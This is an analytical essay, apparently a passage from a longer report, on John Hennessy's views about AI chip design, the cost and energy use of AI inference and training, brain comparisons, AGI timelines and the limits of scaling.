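Hennessy concludes that further progress needs new algorithms, models, chips and manufacturing technology, and that engineers have to design them together. Ma and Patterson give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a few of the model's many parts work on each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts. This method saves arithmetic and makes training cheaper, but it uses more memory because all the experts still have to fit there. Chips already have ample capacity for arithmetic but are short of memory.

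Joint design can also make a difficult technology practical. Placing the processor directly beneath the memory would shorten the path between them and cut power use by a factor of two or three, but the stack is hard to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly to reduce heat, which is acceptable because producing text needs little arithmetic.

Hennessy thinks this brings back the vertically integrated company, which controls several layers of its technology. IBM once made its own chips, disks and software. The personal computer then divided the industry, with Intel making processors and Microsoft the operating system. Now Google and Nvidia each design chips and software together, though TSMC still manufactures the chips. Vahdat says Google has five or six generations of TPU in development at once. It would consider delaying a finished design if its AI laboratory, Google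 DeepMind, proposed a valuable enough change.

This probably favours large companies. In a discussion reported in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), Bill Dally of Nvidia said, "The product is the whole system." He and Norm Jouppi of Google argued that experience with large systems gives established companies an advantage over newcomers. Both men work for established companies, as does Hennessy, but a start-up would struggle to pay for work on chips, networks, software and cooling at once.

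Huang claims that joint design has produced much larger gains than Moore's law. He said that better transistors alone would have made Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system about 1.5 times as good as the previous generation, Hopper, but that it produced 35 times as many tokens per watt. He also cited an outside analyst who estimated the gain at 50 times.

The 35-fold figure applies to fast, expensive services, and the average gain is probably much smaller. In Huang's simplified example, a data centre divides its power equally among four price levels, and Blackwell earns about five times as much, apparently compared with Hopper. Part of that gain comes from selling faster answers at higher prices. Some of the improvement also came from 4-bit numbers, a change that Nvidia can hardly repeat many times. But it can continue to link more processors. Blackwell joins 72, and a later system will join 144.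 Huang is probably right that joint design has beaten Moore's law. This suggests that Hennessy is too pessimistic if he means that large gains are over, though on his slide he says only that the easy gains are over.

Another objection is that specialised chips may hold back new ideas. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea beats a better one because it suits the available chips. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *AI+HW 2035* that AI models change within months but chips take years to develop, so engineers optimise future chips for present models. They propose designing chips and models more closely together, with the goal of making AI 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year.

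Closer joint design could make Hooker's problem worse, because a chip closely fitted to today's models may run a different kind of model badly. In his January 2026 slides, Hennessy describes neural networks as a crude model of neurons but "good for silicon", and asks whether a better basis for general intelligence exists. If one exists and reads memory in unpredictable patterns, a large grid of multipliers would be of little use for running it.

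Chipmakers can reduce the risk by giving up some efficiency. Google's 8t and 8i chips can each do the other's work, though less well, so Google does not have to predict the demand for training and inference over the chips' six-year life. Engineers can also use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. Hennessy told Software Engineering Daily that FPGAs lose significant efficiency but could make sense when algorithms are changing quickly.

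## What he says this means for the cost, power use and pace of AI

Now that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, more computing for AI takes more money and electricity unless developers find savings elsewhere. Hennessy's most widely repeated remark on this came in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. VOA's *Google Grits Over AI Costs*, which carries the Reuters report, also quotes him as saying "It's inference costs you have to drive down" and predicting that this would be "a couple year problem at worst".

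### The cost of an answer

The same report cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a search cost Google about a fifth of a cent, so ten times as much would be about 2 cents. This roughly matches a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in The Japan Times's version of the report, that ChatGPT cost "a couple or more cents per conversation".

Analysts also projected that Google would spend an extra $6 billion a year if a chatbot answered half of its 3.3 trillion yearly queries in 50 words each. That implies a much lower cost:

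$6 billion / 1.65 trillion answers ≈ 0.36 cents extra per answer

Including the fifth of a cent for the search itself, such an answer would cost nearly three times as much as a search alone. A tenfold cost would have added about $30 billion to Alphabet's costs, half its profit for 2022. The estimates probably differ because a conversation usually contains several answers of more than 50 words. Hennessy's tenfold figure was a fair guess for a whole conversation but too high for a short answer.

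His forecast has held up well. About two years later Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and Google, said that the cost of serving a given query had fallen "dramatically" in 18 months. He now considered delay a tighter limit than cost, according to MediaPost's *Google's Pichai Explains Cost Of Serving AI Search Queries*. Pichai gave no figures and had investors to reassure, but the International Energy Agency estimates that the electricity used for a given AI task has also fallen, recently by at least tenfold a year, Enlit reports.

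### How a remark about money became a claim about electricity

Hennessy spoke only of cost, but many people know his remark as the claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times the electricity of a Google search. The change came in October 2023, when de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per search by Hennessy's ten to get about 3 Wh per request. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour.

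This step works only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a search and of a chatbot answer. That share is small anyway. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3 Wh costs 0.03 cents, or 1.5 percent of the 2 cents that Hennessy's remark implies. Google's figure for a search was also 14 years old by then.

But de Vries also had another basis for the number. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT's servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day to answer 195 million requests, which is at most 2.9 Wh each. Accounts that trace the claim only to Hennessy, such as *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), therefore make its basis look weaker than it was. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* points out problems with the SemiAnalysis estimate too: it assumed answers of about 1,500 words and servers running at maximum power.

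Goldman Sachs and the *Washington Post* both repeated the claim in 2024, according to *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, and 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

By then it was out of date. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity Google's own machines used to answer prompts in its Gemini app, and found a median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt in May 2025, including idle machines and cooling. That is less than Google's 2009 figure for a search, though a search today probably uses less than it did then. Epoch AI estimates 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, and Altman has given a figure of 0.34 Wh.

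Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median prompt's energy use had fallen 33-fold in a year. If so, it was about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that critics call a myth, so 3 Wh may have been roughly right for 2023. The 33-fold fall is hard to interpret because Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for whichever model handles the middle prompt. Moving many users to a smaller model can therefore cut the figure sharply in one step. The measurement also leaves out the energy used for training.

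A median doesn't reflect the most demanding requests, which have grown. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, estimates that an ordinary query to a large model uses 0.31 Wh, while one that makes the model reason at length uses 3.91 Wh. If a tenth of queries required such long reasoning, total energy use would rise 2.4-fold.

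AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more energy still. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with a coding agent. Each instruction he typed led to about 12 calls to the model and used roughly 150 Wh, about 600 times as much as the median Gemini prompt. He is a heavy user, and his estimate could be off by a factor of two either way. Hennessy was right only about the cost of a fixed task. People now give AI much larger tasks, so cheaper inference has not reduced spending on it.

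### Training and total demand

In his January 2026 slides at Stanford University, Hennessy says the computation needed to train new models grows about fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. Developers make up the difference by using more chips and running them for longer, both of which take more power and money.

His figures for Google's TPUs illustrate this. Fourfold annual growth multiplies computation by about 65,000 over eight years. Between the TPU v2 and the v7, roughly eight years apart, the arithmetic speed of one chip rose 50-fold. Google also linked 36 times as many chips in a "pod", going from 256 to 9,216. Together these gains make a pod 1,800 times as fast. To do 65,000 times as much computation, a developer would still have to use about 36 times as many pods, or run them for 36 times as long.

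If Hennessy means that chips double in speed every year, he overstates their progress, because a 50-fold gain in eight years is only about 1.6-fold a year. Energy efficiency has improved even more slowly. Hausfather cites Epoch AI's finding that the amount of arithmetic leading AI chips can do per joule doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Alphabet (2025) reports that its data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, which is almost the same rate. If the computation used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the electricity needed to train them grows about 2.8-fold a year. This part of Hennessy's argument is sound as long as the fourfold growth continues.

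He also warns that the power and cost of inference "could swamp" those of training by 2026. For companies with many users, inference overtook training long before that. De Vries notes that inference used 60 percent of Google's AI energy from 2019 to 2021. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024) reports that Schneider Electric, which builds data centres, put inference's share of all AI electricity at 80 percent in 2023.

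Epoch AI's figures for a single model show a similar pattern. It estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, while answering a billion ChatGPT messages a day took about 12.5 megawatts. At that rate, inference would use more energy than the training run within five or six months, and GPT-4o had already been in service for nine months. The comparison leaves out experiments and failed runs, which would raise the total for training. A model with few users can also use less energy in inference than in training. BLOOM, an open research model, used much less.

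It is harder to say whether inference has "swamped" training in 2026, because most developers disclose so little. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84 percent of traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. Hennessy now seems to think the change has happened. TBCY's *John L. Hennessy, Chairman of Alphabet Inc*, a podcast summary, includes among his points a shift in the main computing bottleneck from training to inference.

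The official figures cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. In November 2026, the IEA was still warning that demand could double, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centres' electricity demand rose 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused centres rose 50 percent.

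Ordinary chatbot answers account for very little of the electricity data centres use. A billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each use about 0.1 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.02 percent of the total. The argument over Hennessy's tenfold remark was therefore mostly about a minor part of the problem.

The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused centres to triple by 2030. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate and far below the 2.8-fold growth calculated above for the largest training runs. Both rates can hold for a while because the largest runs are only a small part of the total. The IEA expects shortages to hold back construction in the near term. Amanda Peterson Corio, who leads Google's energy team, named access to power as the first bottleneck and skilled labour as another. Money has been less of an obstacle so far. Five large technology companies invested more than $400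 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a further rise of 75 percent in 2026.

### The comparison with the brain

Hennessy often compares AI's power use with that of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In a talk in September 2025, and again on his slides, he said that a data centre uses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That would be only 20 to 200 kilowatts. The IEA puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts and a large one for AI at 100 megawatts or more, which is at least five million times the power of a brain. In *Silicon Valley's Secret to Innovation is Transfer of People*, a report on the talk, Sun (2025) reports that he also said a single AI model can require megawatts, which is more than his comparison implies for a whole data centre.

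The correct ratio would not mean much either, because a data centre serves many people at once. Energy per task is a better measure, and AI does surprisingly well on it. The median Gemini prompt uses as much energy as a brain does in 43 seconds, and few people could write a good answer to a hard question in that time. One of Hausfather's instructions to his coding agent uses as much energy as a brain does in seven and a half hours, but a programmer may need longer than that to do the same work.

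Hennessy's case is much stronger for learning. A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. By Epoch AI's figures, training a model like GPT-4o took 43,000 to 54,000 megawatt-hours, or 12,000 to 15,000 times as much. AI also needs far more examples. Hennessy told Software Engineering Daily that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had to play 90 million games to become superb. In his slides, he puts the number for a top human player at perhaps 10,000.

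He called the chess comparison "a bit of apples and oranges", because the program and the brain learn so differently. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with, which the 3.5 megawatt-hours don't include. A company can also train a model once and copy it, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The training energy was less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours for each of the 300 million users ChatGPT had at the time.

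The brain proves that a physical system can learn language and general reasoning on very little power. This is a good reason to look for better learning methods, as Hennessy recommends, but it does not show what those methods are or whether they would work on silicon chips.

### When he expects AGI

On his slides, Hennessy describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as broad reasoning at the level of human experts. His forecasts sound as though AGI were coming closer, but the dates they imply have barely moved:

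| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A decade | About 2033 |
| September 2025 | Less than ten years | Before late 2035 |
| January 2026 | "5-10 years?" | 2031 to 2036 |

The 2023 entry is uncertain. TDK Ventures reports that Hennessy had halved an earlier estimate of 20 to 40 years, which would give 10 to 20, but then gives his forecast as a decade. He used the word "singularity" there but described much the same thing, a computer whose intelligence even experts in several fields could not tell from a human's. If he meant 10 to 20 years, his expected date became earlier between 2023 and 2026.

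He also has doubts about current methods. In The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*, he calls the rate of progress "simply stunning" but says AI is "a long way" from the level of human experts on really hard problems. One of his slides says that "simply scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI". His forecast of five to ten years therefore depends on someone finding a better method in that time. The question mark on his slide is appropriate because it is very hard to predict when such a breakthrough will happen.

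Another slide gives AI an "F" as evidence of how far it still has to go, because the best model scored under 40 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. The grade was misleading even in January 2026. An expert in one field would probably fail most of the questions from the others, so a score of 40 percent may reflect only the exam's difficulty and does not show that a model reasons less well than an expert.

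The slide looks even less accurate now, because "a long way" from experts on really hard problems no longer describes AI in mathematics. In his September 2025 talk, Hennessy described AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as "PhD-level math". That was an exaggeration, but AI now does mathematics well beyond that level. This is not yet broad expertise, because mathematics is only one field and computers can check its answers unusually well.

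### Whether scaling can continue

One argument for Hennessy's doubts about scaling is that it brings diminishing returns. Neil Thompson of MIT told Physics Today in 2024 that halving a language model's errors takes 1.9 million times as much computing. Even if the computing used quadrupled every year, an increase that large would take more than ten years. Hennessy also says developers may run out of useful text on the web between 2030 and 2032.

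Power is less likely to stop the growth this decade. If computation for the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year, efficiency doubles every two years and a run still lasts three months, a run five years after GPT-4o would need about 180 times as much power as GPT-4o's did, or roughly 3,600 to 4,500 megawatts. *From myth to metrics* puts the largest planned data centre at 5,000 megawatts, and a developer could also divide the work among several sites or let it run for longer.

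The shortage of text may also matter less than Hennessy suggests. AlphaZero needed no human games because it produced its own data by playing itself. Developers can do something similar wherever a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It is less clear how they would do so in law or history, where no program can reliably check the answer.

Thompson's figure also depends on methods staying the same, and they rarely do. Eighteen months after GPT-3, Google produced a model that outperformed it and took about a third of the energy to train. Developers now scale inference as well, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Supporters of scaling can fairly count this as scaling, since it uses more computing on a similar kind of model, though Hennessy could count it as one of the new methods he has called for. AI's results in 2026 came from both more computing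 and better methods, so they don't show whether scaling alone would have been enough.
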